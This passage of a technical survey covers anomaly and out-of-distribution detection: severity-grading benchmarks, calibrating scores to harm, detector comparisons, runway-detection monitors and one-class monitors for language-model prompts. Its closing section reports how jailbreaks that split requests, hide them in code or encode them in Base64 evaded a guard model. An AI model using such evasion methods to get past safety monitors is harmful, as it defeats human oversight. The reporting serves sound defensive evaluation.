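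The benchmark compares ten conventional detectors with four language models that accept images (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku). Each language model received three normal images, the test image and a description of the severity levels, and gave a score from 0 to 100. The instructions for factory products reserved scores of 71 to 100 for defects that make the item unusable or expensive to repair. The conventional detectors received no description of severity.

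| Dataset | Subsets | Levels, including normal | Best conventional C-index | Best language model C-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiDogs-MAD (dog breeds) | 5 | 5 | 80% | 97% |
| MVTec-MAD (factory products) | 14 | 4 | 81% | 84% |
| VisA-MAD (factory products) | 9 | 4 | 90% | 78% |
| SkinLesion-MAD (skin lesions) | 1 | 4 | 82% | 86% |
| Covid19-MAD (chest X-rays) | 1 | 7 | 67% | 81% |
| DRD-MAD (diabetic eye disease) | 1 | 5 | 66% | 69% |

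A C-index above 80% looks like good grading, but many of the pairs it counts compare an anomaly with a normal image. In the skin dataset, these make up 51% of the pairs. A detector that recognised every lesion and then graded the lesions at random would have a C-index of 76%. Removing the normal images from the calculation gives a clearer picture:

| Method, on skin lesions | AUROC | C-index | Pairs of lesions in the right order |
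|---|---|---|---|
| CFLOW-AD (density of features) | 1.00 | 73% | 44% |
| PatchCore (distance to stored normal patches) | 1.00 | 77% | 52% |
| RRD (a network trained to imitate another on normal images) | 1.00 | 82% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 86% | 71% |

PatchCore detected every lesion but was hardly better than chance at identifying the more dangerous of two. Even the detection result may be inflated, because the images of healthy skin and lesions came from different photo collections.

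The language models look even better on tau-b. On the skin images, GPT-4o reached 0.69 and RRD 0.56, but more than half of this gap comes from language models often repeating the same score, which raises tau-b. With the same C-index and no ties, GPT-4o's tau-b would have been 0.61.

Cao and colleagues also examined whether the methods that detect anomalies well also grade their severity well. Across the 14 methods, the rank correlation between average AUROC and average C-index was 0.97. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the pairs that determine the AUROC also count towards the C-index. On the dog dataset, the one-class classifier IGD had the best AUROC of the conventional detectors, at 0.95, but ordered only 59% of pairs of anomalies correctly by severity. RRD had a lower AUROC, 0.82, but ordered 76% of the pairs correctly.

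Most methods detected the most severe anomalies more reliably than milder ones. One exception was RRD on one type of circuit board, where its AUROC was 0.98 for minor defects, 0.93 for moderate ones and 0.79 for severe ones, though there were only 14 minor and 19 severe examples.

Whether severity grades match actual harm matters to users who want to tolerate small departures, such as harmless moles. When Cao and colleagues counted mild anomalies as normal, performance usually fell, because many detectors gave mild and serious anomalies similar scores. Raising the threshold can't separate the two groups if their scores overlap.

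### The size of a defect

Conventional detectors tend to give higher scores to anomalies that cover more of the image. To measure this, Cao and colleagues regraded the factory defects by area instead of cost. The C-index of the seven conventional detectors they compared rose by 6 to 12 percentage points on MVTec-MAD and by 2 to 4 on VisA-MAD. Area works well as a grade for surface scratches, but it can understate the severity of a severed electrical wire, which may occupy only a few pixels.

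The language models depended less on area, with increases of 3 to 6 points on MVTec-MAD and less than half a point on VisA-MAD. They were also worse than most of the conventional detectors at finding defects in VisA-MAD. Cao and colleagues therefore suggest using a conventional detector to find anomalies and a language model to grade them, but they did not test this combination.

Poor image quality can make the grades from both kinds of method unreliable. Adding noise lowered the C-index on skin lesions from 82% to 48% for RRD and from 86% to 55% for GPT-4o. Changing the brightness lowered it less, to 80% for RRD and 81% for GPT-4o.

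### Later evidence on language models

The language models in MAD-Bench date from 2024, so its results are weak evidence of how well current models grade severity. Later studies have tested related abilities, though not on the same images. *CAVE* (2025), a collection of photographs of odd situations, includes severity ratings by three people on a scale of 1 to 5. Ratings from GPT-4o and the open model InternVL agreed strongly with the average human rating.

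*Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) found weaker agreement between human and model severity ratings. When shown text with images, people rated a wrong colour about 20 points less severe than a wrong age, but GPT-4o rated the two errors about equally severe. Its ratings also rose by 32 points when it saw the text alone, while human ratings hardly changed.

*Probe-VAD* (2026) tests a model's judgment of video against several ordered statements about severity instead of one. Using more levels improved the ranking of anomalies on the video benchmark MSAD, though a moderate number gave most of the gain. The exact placement of the levels made little difference.

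### Distance and model error

Wrong answers are easier to count than damage, so they offer a more direct test. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026) studied models that look for security flaws in C and C++ code. The test set paired 845 vulnerable functions with their repaired versions, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

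The anomaly score was the distance from a function's features to those of the nearest training example. The researchers sorted the 1,690 functions by this distance and divided them into ten bins of 169. A classifier based on the language model CodeBERT was right 83% of the time in the nearest bin and 48% of the time in the farthest, about the same as guessing. It wrongly called 17% of repaired functions vulnerable in the nearest bin and 63% in the farthest.

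The distance is much less informative about a single function. A randomly chosen wrong answer had a greater distance than a randomly chosen correct one only 59% of the time. A team can use a grade like this to decide which batches of code need more checking, but the grade often ranks an individual error below a correct answer.

Distance and accuracy also varied with the kind of change. Functions with flaws disclosed in 2024, later than those in the training data, had the largest average distance, 0.71, and the classifier's accuracy on them was 57%. Functions from unfamiliar software projects were closer, at about 0.65, but accuracy on them was only 52%. The classifier missed 45% of the flaws in the later group, while in the unfamiliar projects it raised false alarms on 51% of the repaired functions. An undetected flaw usually does more harm than a false alarm, so counting errors is not enough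 to determine which group is more harmful.

Some flaws are also hard to recognise in familiar code. "Use after free" errors, in which a program uses memory it has already released, had an average distance of 0.57, and accuracy on them was 54%. Null pointer errors had a larger average distance, 0.66, but accuracy on them was higher, at 60%.

Ievtushenko and colleagues found a better predictor of false alarms on repaired functions. They measured whether each function was closer to vulnerable training examples than to repaired ones. The false alarm rate rose from 9% in the tenth of functions with the lowest risk on this measure to 59% in the tenth with the highest. Unlike a one-class score, this measure needs labels for the training data.

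The distances also partly predicted the errors of a separate model, Qwen2.5-Coder. Its accuracy fell from 68% in the nearest bin to 54% in the farthest, while its average confidence fell only from about 0.81 to 0.78.

### Severity tiers for simulated faults

In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) set the severity levels of their test faults before running any detector, so that they could not use the results to pick levels that made a favoured detector look good. They used nine kinds of fault and six simulated tasks, including the moon landing from their earlier benchmark.

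For each combination of task and fault, they ran a trial controller at a range of fault settings and measured the effect, such as how far the recorded states departed from those of an otherwise identical run without the fault. They then used isotonic regression to fit a step-shaped curve that never falls as the setting rises. From the curve they chose five tiers, at about 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect the fault could produce in that task.

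Only 39 of the 54 combinations passed the checks. Some failed because a higher setting produced a smaller effect, and others because the fault did not have five distinct levels of effect. Four kinds of fault passed in all six tasks: noisy sensors, sensor dropouts, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck actuator.

The detectors differed most on weak faults. At the lowest tier, the new detector had an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.83 for PEDM, the detector that predicts the next state. At the highest tiers, the gap was 0.01 to 0.02. These AUROCs measure how well each detector separates faulty steps from normal ones, so they do not show that a higher score means a higher tier when different faults occur together.

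Mittag and colleagues warn against treating the tiers as a measure of a fault's size. Each tier is relative to the maximum for its own fault and task, so third-tier sensor noise and a third-tier stuck actuator can have very different effects. The effects may also differ for controllers other than the one used in the trial. The trial measured changes in readings or actions, which do not necessarily lead to a crash.

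Delayed sensor readings can stay close to normal data because a value from a few steps earlier is still plausible. The new detector's AUROC for this fault was only about 0.68 in the moon-landing test, but a controller that acts on old readings could steer badly.

### Several statistics instead of one

A single score cannot distinguish inputs that are equally far from normal in different directions. In the circle from the SVDD example, the points (3, 0) and (0, 3) both score 3. If the first feature is brightness and the second is crack length, a harmless difference in brightness gets the same score as a dangerous crack.

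Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that, unless a score almost completely identifies the input, two different OOD distributions have scores distributed exactly like those of normal data. No test based on that score alone can tell the three distributions apart. The proof doesn't require the score to be a single number, so a list of several statistics can also have this blind spot, though usually a smaller one.

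The DISC method uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from normal images. It adds noise to the input at several strengths, removes it, and compares the noisy and cleaned versions on pixel values, visual structure, texture and other properties. A second model can use the resulting list of numbers to identify the type of shift.

With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the types were adversarial attacks, mirrored images, images with 20% of the pixels blacked out, butterflies and handwritten digits. The table shows how often a small network trained on labelled examples classified the type correctly.

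| Input to the network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best of ten standard scores | 53% | 23% |
| All ten standard scores | 71% | 34% |
| DISC | 71% | 62% |

Combining ten existing scores worked as well as DISC on CIFAR-10, so a designer may not need a diffusion model, but DISC did much better on ImageNet. DISC takes more computation than a standard detector because it has to clean the image at many noise strengths.

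A designer can assign a different response to each type of shift, although the type is not a severity grade. A mirrored image might need no action, while a suspected attack should go to a person even if its anomaly score is modest.

### Calibrating grades to harm

To turn a score into an estimate of harm, a developer needs records of what happened after inputs with different scores. Each record should include the raw score, the kind of anomaly and the harm, in units that matter to the operator, such as repair cost or hours of lost production. The records should also cover some inputs that the monitor did not flag, since harmful inputs with low scores would otherwise be missing.

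*Adaptive graph-based algorithms for conditional anomaly detection and semi-supervised learning* (2026) describes a hospital study in which clinicians reviewed alerts about unusual treatment decisions, such as a missing laboratory test or medication. They judged 19% of the alerts with low scores to be true alerts, and 72% of those with high scores. The clinicians often disagreed with one another, with a kappa between 0.32 and 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several people should therefore label each incident.

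The next step is a monotone fit, such as isotonic regression, which estimates the risk of harm at each score on the assumption that it never falls as the score rises. Suppose the monitor in the running example has flagged 100 inputs, and reviewers have established which of them caused harm:

| Score | Flagged inputs | Harmful | Observed rate | Rate after the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 3 | 40 | 4 | 10% | 10% |
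| 3 to 4 | 30 | 9 | 30% | 26% |
| 4 to 6 | 20 | 4 | 20% | 26% |
| Above 6 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 60% |

The observed rate of harm drops between the second and third groups, so the fit merges them into one group with 13 harmful inputs out of 50. The new input that scores 3.6 then has an estimated 26% risk of harm. An operator can weigh this risk against the cost of stopping the machine, which a grade of "1.5 times the threshold" doesn't allow.

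A hundred incidents give only rough estimates. If six of the ten inputs in the top group are harmful, the true rate in that group could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. To show with 95% confidence that the risk of harm in a grade is below 1%, you need at least 299 incidents in that grade, none of them harmful, by the same calculation as for false alarm rates.

The developer should look at the observed rates before fitting the curve. If harm falls as scores rise, as it would for the bearing detector, the fitted curve will be flat and every input will get the same grade. Interventions can also distort the records. If the system stops the machine whenever a score exceeds 6, those inputs will appear harmless, so reviewers have to estimate what would have happened if the machine had kept running.

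A curve that fits past incidents may mispredict the harm from a new kind of anomaly. Mittag and colleagues recommend testing detectors on families of anomalies that their designers did not use, and grades can be tested the same way. The developer leaves out one kind of incident, fits the curve to the rest and compares its predictions with the harm that the omitted kind caused. Suppose twelve cracked brackets score between 2.4 and 3 and nine later fail, but a curve fitted to scratches, stains and lighting changes predicts about one failure. Cracks then need their own grade. An unfamiliar anomaly with a low score should not get a low grade until a person has reviewed it.

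## Comparison with other detectors on image classifiers

A one-class classifier needs only normal examples. A designer who has already trained an image classifier also has class labels and the classifier's outputs, and most other detectors use one or both. In the formulas below, f_k is the network's logit, or raw score, for class k, and p_k is the softmax probability for that class.

### Softmax confidence and energy

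The simplest rival flags images on which the classifier has low confidence:

s(x) = 1 − max p_k

This score requires almost no extra computation. One weakness is that networks can be confident about unfamiliar images, such as the house numbers in the first section. They can also be unsure about normal images, because some of these are ambiguous. Li and colleagues examined ImageNet photographs to which annotators had given more than one correct label. Scores based on the classifier's outputs separated these normal photographs from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

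The energy score uses the logits before softmax turns them into shares:

s(x) = −T log Σ e^(f_k/T)

With the temperature T set to 1, as it often is, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 94% and an energy of −4.1. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the confidence at 94% but lowers the energy to −14.1. Energy therefore reflects the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. This helps when OOD images produce small logits, but an OOD image that produces one large logit still looks normal.

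*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) compared the two scores using a network trained on CIFAR-10. Energy had a higher AUROC on CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to CIFAR-10's (0.85 against 0.83) and a lower one on images of house numbers (0.84 against 0.86).

### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points. One score adds up how much their answers vary:

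s(x) = Σ Var(p_k), summed over the classes

The score measures disagreement between networks and does not reflect uncertainty that they share. Suppose five networks classify an image as a cat or a dog. If three give "cat" 90% and two give it 10%, the score is 0.31. If all five give it 50%, the score is 0, although every network is unsure.

Li and colleagues object that disagreement shrinks as normal training data grows, even though OOD inputs are no less likely. They tested this with a related method that estimates a range of plausible weights for a network's last layer. As they added training images of airplanes, dogs and trucks, OOD detection got worse and approached the performance of a single network.

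In Ray's experiment, a five-network ensemble had an average AUROC of 0.88 over three OOD collections, compared with 0.87 for the softmax score of a single network. However, the ensemble classified 95% of normal test images correctly and the single network only 87%, so some of the ensemble's small advantage in AUROC may come from better-trained members. The ensemble also takes about five times as much computation.

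### Generative likelihood

A generative model estimates the density p(x) of normal images, and a natural anomaly score is

s(x) = −log p(x)

This detector is a one-class classifier, but it can assign a higher likelihood to OOD images than to normal ones. Suppose the 3,072 pixel values in a normal colour image are independent and Gaussian, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The OOD images have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, so they have less contrast. Their pixels lie closer to the mean, where the density is highest, so their log density is on average 1,152 higher than that of normal images. Almost every OOD image therefore gets a lower anomaly score than every normal image.

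The designer could also flag images whose likelihood is unusually high. Li and colleagues argue, however, that there are several ways to define a typical likelihood, which can give very different results, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

Even a perfect model of normal data may not give the best detector. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is OOD depend on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), and a model of normal data gives only the denominator. In an example from Li and colleagues, normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The true density of the normal data gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below zero, gives 0.92 because its score rises with x, but choosing that model requires knowing which side the OOD data lie on.

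The same thing happens with real images. Li and colleagues trained generative models of different sizes on photographs of faces, and the models that fitted the faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

### Training on example outliers

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of outliers. It minimises

average CE(p(x), y) over normal images + α × average CE(p(x′), u) over outliers

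CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty for giving the target a low probability. The target y is the correct label, the target u gives every class an equal share, and α sets the weight of the outliers. With ten classes, the penalty for an outlier is lowest, at 2.3, when the network gives each class 10%. The penalty rises to 4.2 if the network gives one class 91% and the others 1% each. After training, the designer can use the ordinary softmax score.

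Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier in this way. Detection improved on most datasets of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. Classification accuracy fell on normal images, and by more than 10% on images with changed conditions. A network that has learned to be unsure about varied images may be less able to classify a blurred or noisy photograph of a familiar object.

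Example outliers do not always improve detection either. *RankOOD* (2025), a detector based on class rankings, beat every outlier-exposure method in its comparison on far OOD images when the normal data were CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. Ray trained a small network to combine several scores, using house numbers and random noise as outliers. A version trained with noise alone had an AUROC of 0.92 on new house numbers, the same as the version trained with both.

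| Detector | What it needs besides normal images |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Class labels and the classifier's output shares |
| Energy | Class labels and access to the logits |
| Ensemble disagreement | Class labels and several trained networks |
| Generative likelihood | A generative model, but no labels |
| Outlier exposure | Class labels, example outliers and control over training |

The Mahalanobis variant with one mean per class also needs labels. A nearest-neighbour detector does not need them directly, but if it uses a classifier's features, training that classifier required labels.

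### Results on near and far OOD images

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors under the OpenOOD protocol. Its method groups similar training images and defines a box for each group from the lowest and highest value of each feature. The score for each class is the total distance by which a new image's features fall outside the closest box. The version in the table averages these scores over the classes, weighted by the softmax probabilities.

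The table gives AUROCs. The network is ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Classifier outputs* | | | | | | |
| Softmax confidence | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| ODIN | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| GEN | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
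| *Outputs after adjusting inner activations* | | | | | | |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| SCALE | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| *Feature distances* | | | | | | |
| Mahalanobis, one mean per class | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
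| Boxes, weighted by class | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

No detector is best in every column. Feature distances do well on CIFAR-10, while SCALE leads on ImageNet. On near OOD images, plain softmax confidence is always within about five points of the best method.

The box method's results may slightly overstate its performance, because Yahiaoui and colleagues studied the choice of layers on the same CIFAR test collections. In that study, adding features from earlier layers to a simpler version of the method raised its AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.83 to 0.90 for far OOD images but lowered it from 0.80 to 0.76 for near ones. Early layers capture colours and textures, which near OOD images share with normal ones.

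Models trained on images together with text form a separate group, since their training data covers far more than the normal dataset. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* uses one of them, CLIP ViT-B/16. With ImageNet as the normal data, the detector's AUROC was 0.97 for textures (far OOD) but 0.84 for NINCO (near OOD).

### Where the classical one-class methods stand

The comparison by Yahiaoui and colleagues does not include a one-class SVM or Deep SVDD. Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index*, describe the one-class SVM as needing little computation but being less effective on large, high-dimensional datasets, and Deep SVDD as able to handle such data but needing much more computation. By contrast, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (2021) had reported that an unsupervised outlier detector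 beat the OOD detectors of the time on common image benchmarks.

In a more recent paper, *COMBOOD*, Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026) tested a classical one-class score, the Mahalanobis distance. They recorded the lowest and highest values entering each activation layer of a ResNet-18 and fitted a single Gaussian to them across all classes. They also combined the Mahalanobis distance with a nearest-neighbour distance. The table gives the AUROCs.

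| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, single cloud | 0.848 | 0.905 | 0.708 | 0.795 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Both combined | 0.911 | 0.946 | 0.788 | 0.859 |

The single cloud came fairly close to nearest neighbours on far OOD images but fell well behind on near ones. Its AUROC also varied widely between datasets, which an average can hide. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it reached 0.997 on house numbers but only 0.80 on handwritten digits.

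The same method can perform very differently across studies. For the Mahalanobis distance with one mean per class, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Yahiaoui and colleagues report a near-OOD AUROC of 0.84 and Rajasekaran and colleagues report 0.59. Ray found 0.57 on the selected CIFAR-100 classes. The studies differ in, for example, training and the choice of OOD images, so their figures should not be ranked together.

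### How the network changes the ranking

ASH, which prunes and rescales a network's inner activations, had an AUROC of 0.96 on far OOD images with ResNet-50. Yahiaoui and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.52, hardly better than guessing, with ViT-B/16, a transformer trained on the same ImageNet classes. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.74 with ResNet-50 to 0.93 with ViT-B/16.

A detector's performance depends on how the network was trained, even when the architecture stays the same. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with different methods. The type of OOD image accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of detector and network accounted for another 21%, more than either the detector or the network did alone.

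Detection tended to improve as the classifier's accuracy rose to about 76%, the level of the standard network, and to decline slightly above that. Some training methods that raise accuracy also compress the features, which makes normal and OOD images overlap more. SCALE had the best average rank, but its results varied widely between networks. Krumpl and colleagues recommend methods based on distances or feature statistics for networks with non-standard training, unless the designer can test several detectors on the network.

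### Comparing detectors at a fixed threshold

A percentile threshold works with any of these scores and gives them all about the same false alarm rate. The missed detection rate differs between scores, and AUROC does not determine it.

Suppose detector A scores 80% of OOD images higher than any normal image, but its scores for the other 20% have the same distribution as its scores for normal images. Detector B's scores are Gaussian for both normal and OOD images, with the same standard deviation, and the mean for OOD images is two standard deviations higher.

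| Detector | AUROC | Missed at a 1% false alarm rate | False alarms when catching 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 20% | 75% |
| B | 0.92 | 63% | 36% |

B has the higher AUROC, but a designer who can tolerate only 1% false alarms should choose A.

Detectors with similar AUROCs can also differ in their false alarm rates on real images. For near OOD images with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, ODIN has an AUROC of 0.83 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.84. Yet at thresholds that catch 95% of the OOD images, ODIN flags 76% of normal images and the Mahalanobis distance flags 50%. GEN has a very slightly higher AUROC than softmax confidence on the same images but flags more normal images, 54% against 48%. All four detectors flag about half of the normal images or more at these thresholds, so little can be inferred about a monitor whose false alarms are limited to 1%.

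Safety factors can also be used with these scores, but they cause the same problems as with other capped or negative scores. With ten classes, the largest softmax share is at least 10%, so the softmax anomaly score cannot exceed 0.9. If the 99th percentile is 0.75 or higher, a factor of 1.2 raises the threshold to at least 0.9, and no image can exceed it. Energy scores are usually negative, so the same factor lowers their threshold. A fair comparison therefore sets every detector to the same false alarm rate on the same calibration images, then counts the misses for each kind of OOD image.

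### Monitors for landing an aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three kinds of monitor for a network that finds the runway in images from an approaching aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, marked it inaccurately or reported one that was not there.

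- The operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the limits set for a landing. For example, the aircraft must be no more than three nautical miles away.
- The OOD monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges. It flags the image if any of the four is beyond an extreme percentile of the training images, such as the 1st, so it is a simple one-class classifier with percentile thresholds.
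- The out-of-model-scope monitor draws boxes around the network's logits for correct training detections and flags detections that fall outside them.

Every percentage in the next two tables except those in the last column of the first is a share of all test images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Share of rejections that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
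| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The network was wrong on 20% of the images, so if a monitor rejected images at random, about 20% of its rejections would be errors. For the OOD monitor, the figure was 21%, hardly better than chance. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught about as many errors as the OOD monitor, with fewer than half as many false alarms. All three monitors together caught nearly half of the errors but also rejected 39% of the correct answers.

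Dario and colleagues then degraded the test images in five ways, at three levels of severity. The order of the two image-based monitors often reversed:

| Degradation | Network errors | Errors caught, OOD | Correct answers rejected, OOD | Errors caught, out-of-model-scope | Correct answers rejected, out-of-model-scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
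| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |

The OOD monitor caught every error under heavy noise because it rejected every image. It also rejected almost every image with light noise, although the network still classified about two thirds of those correctly. Medium frosted blur caused many errors but had little effect on the four image properties, so the monitor missed most of those errors. The out-of-model-scope monitor missed most errors throughout, possibly because the degradation also disturbs the logits it relies on.

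Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct answers for use in a safety-critical system. Their study doesn't show which kind of monitor is best in general, because they tested one simple example of each and did not match the false alarm rates. They also treated each image separately, whereas an aircraft collects many images during a landing and could wait for several alarms before acting.

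### Unfamiliar, uncertain or wrong

Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment of the usual scores can fix OOD detection with an ordinary classifier. Feature distances measure whether an input has unusual features, while softmax confidence and energy reflect how clearly the classifier assigns the input to one of its known classes. None of these scores directly measures whether the input came from a different distribution, which, as the first section explained, is a separate question from whether the classifier's answer is wrong.

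To measure how much these properties differ, Krumpl and colleagues split normal test images into correctly classified and misclassified ones and computed three AUROCs for each detector. GRAM, one of the three detectors in the table, compares feature statistics from many layers with those of the training images.

| Detector | OOD vs correctly classified | OOD vs misclassified | Misclassified vs correctly classified |
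|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| GRAM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

All three detectors separate OOD images from correctly classified ones about equally well. But softmax confidence often fails to separate OOD images from in-distribution images that the classifier gets wrong, and GRAM gives no information about those errors.

This confusion is arguably an advantage if the aim is to catch wrong answers. A monitor using softmax confidence can flag both unfamiliar images and familiar ones that the classifier gets wrong, and the operator may not care which is which. Dario and colleagues classify any monitor that reads a network's features or outputs as an out-of-model-scope monitor, and similarly argue that researchers should judge it by the errors it catches.

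Another approach is to combine scores that measure different things. Li and colleagues added a Mahalanobis score to softmax confidence. The sum helped some networks detect textures but had no clear advantage on two other OOD datasets. If neither score can distinguish an OOD image from a normal one, adding them does not help.

Larger networks with broader training learn more of the relevant features, and Li and colleagues accept that this generally improves detection. To see how much further it could improve, they trained a linear classifier on both normal and OOD features, which a real designer could not do. Even with the largest network they tested, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult collection of new ImageNet classes was below 0.95, and the practical detectors did worse. A more flexible classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot, so their description of the shortfall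 as irreducible is too strong.

### When OOD detection is possible at all

Learnability theory studies whether any algorithm could succeed with enough normal examples. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) assumes that the designer knows which pairs of normal and OOD distributions are possible but sees examples only from the normal one. The designer aims to bring the overall error rate as close as desired to the lowest possible, with high probability.

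They call detection uniformly learnable if one sample size is enough for every possible pair of distributions. They call it non-uniformly learnable if an algorithm always reaches the target eventually, but the number of examples it needs depends on the pair and may have no upper limit.

| What the designer can assume | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and OOD regions do not overlap | Not in general | Not in general |
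| The regions are more than a distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and either the normal or the OOD density is smooth | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex | Not with two or more features | Not with two or more features |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex and has a density | Yes | No, even with a known maximum width |

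The result in the first row arises because a finite set of normal examples always leaves gaps, and without further assumptions OOD inputs could lie in any of them. This is true even when the normal and OOD regions do not overlap and so could in principle be told apart perfectly.

A minimum distance τ between the normal and OOD regions solves this. No OOD input can be within τ of a normal example, so the detector can accept everything within that distance and flag the rest without missing any OOD input. This is a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. Its false alarm rate falls towards zero as normal examples fill the normal region.

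However, the number of examples needed can be enormous. If normal data are spread evenly over a cube with sides of 10τ, covering it takes at least 5^d examples for d features, which is 25 for two features and about 95 trillion for 20. Real images are not spread evenly, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data have helpful properties such as this.

Li and colleagues' objection still holds despite their results, because the gap has to exist in the features that the detector uses. Photographs of cats and dogs differ, but a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gives them overlapping features. Giving the detector more photographs of cats would not help, but using features that separate cats from dogs might.

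## One-class detection on language models

A one-class detector can also monitor the prompts or whole conversations sent to a language model. Its input is either the model's internal activations or an embedding from an encoder, which is a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The detector learns from examples of ordinary, safe use. A high score means that a text is unlike those examples, not that it is harmful. The detector may flag a harmless recipe because it is in Swahili, and miss a request for help with a scam because it reads like any other request.

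The usual alternative is a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe text. Guard models can miss kinds of attack that were absent from their training data. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested the guard model LlamaGuard-8B on 100 unsafe prompts, and it caught 72%. They then rewrote the prompts as jailbreaks, which are designed to get around a model's safety rules. LlamaGuard caught 50% when the request was split into pieces for the model to join up, 20% when it was hidden in program code, and 12% when it was encoded in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits.

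### Fitting a detector to safe text

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, fit a detector called T3 to about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. Three encoders each turn a prompt into an embedding of length 1. Around each safe prompt, T3 draws a ball just large enough to hold its k nearest safe neighbours. Around the new prompt, it draws a ball that reaches the k-th nearest of the other prompts in the test. It then computes four measures, two of which have names that usually mean something else:

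- Precision is 1 if the new prompt is inside any safe prompt's ball, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of safe prompts' balls that contain the new prompt, divided by k times the number of safe prompts.
- Recall is the share of safe prompts inside the new prompt's ball.
- Coverage is 1 if the new prompt's ball contains any safe prompt, and 0 otherwise.

T3 uses three encoders to compute 12 numbers for each prompt. It fits a one-class SVM or a mixture of Gaussians to the numbers from safe prompts, then scores a new prompt by how poorly its numbers fit that model.

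For each benchmark, Ganguly and colleagues choose the threshold that catches 95% of the harmful examples, rather than a percentile of safe scores, and report how many safe prompts it flags. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but an operator who has only safe text could not set that threshold.

The evaluation used 18 benchmarks, covering toxicity, hate speech, jailbreaks, several languages and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The table shows false alarm rates for six of them and uses the SVM version of T3. PolyGuard and DuoGuard are guard models, and Perspective API is a commercial moderation service.

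| Harmful examples | T3 | PolyGuard | DuoGuard | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 2% | 53% | 75% | 52% |
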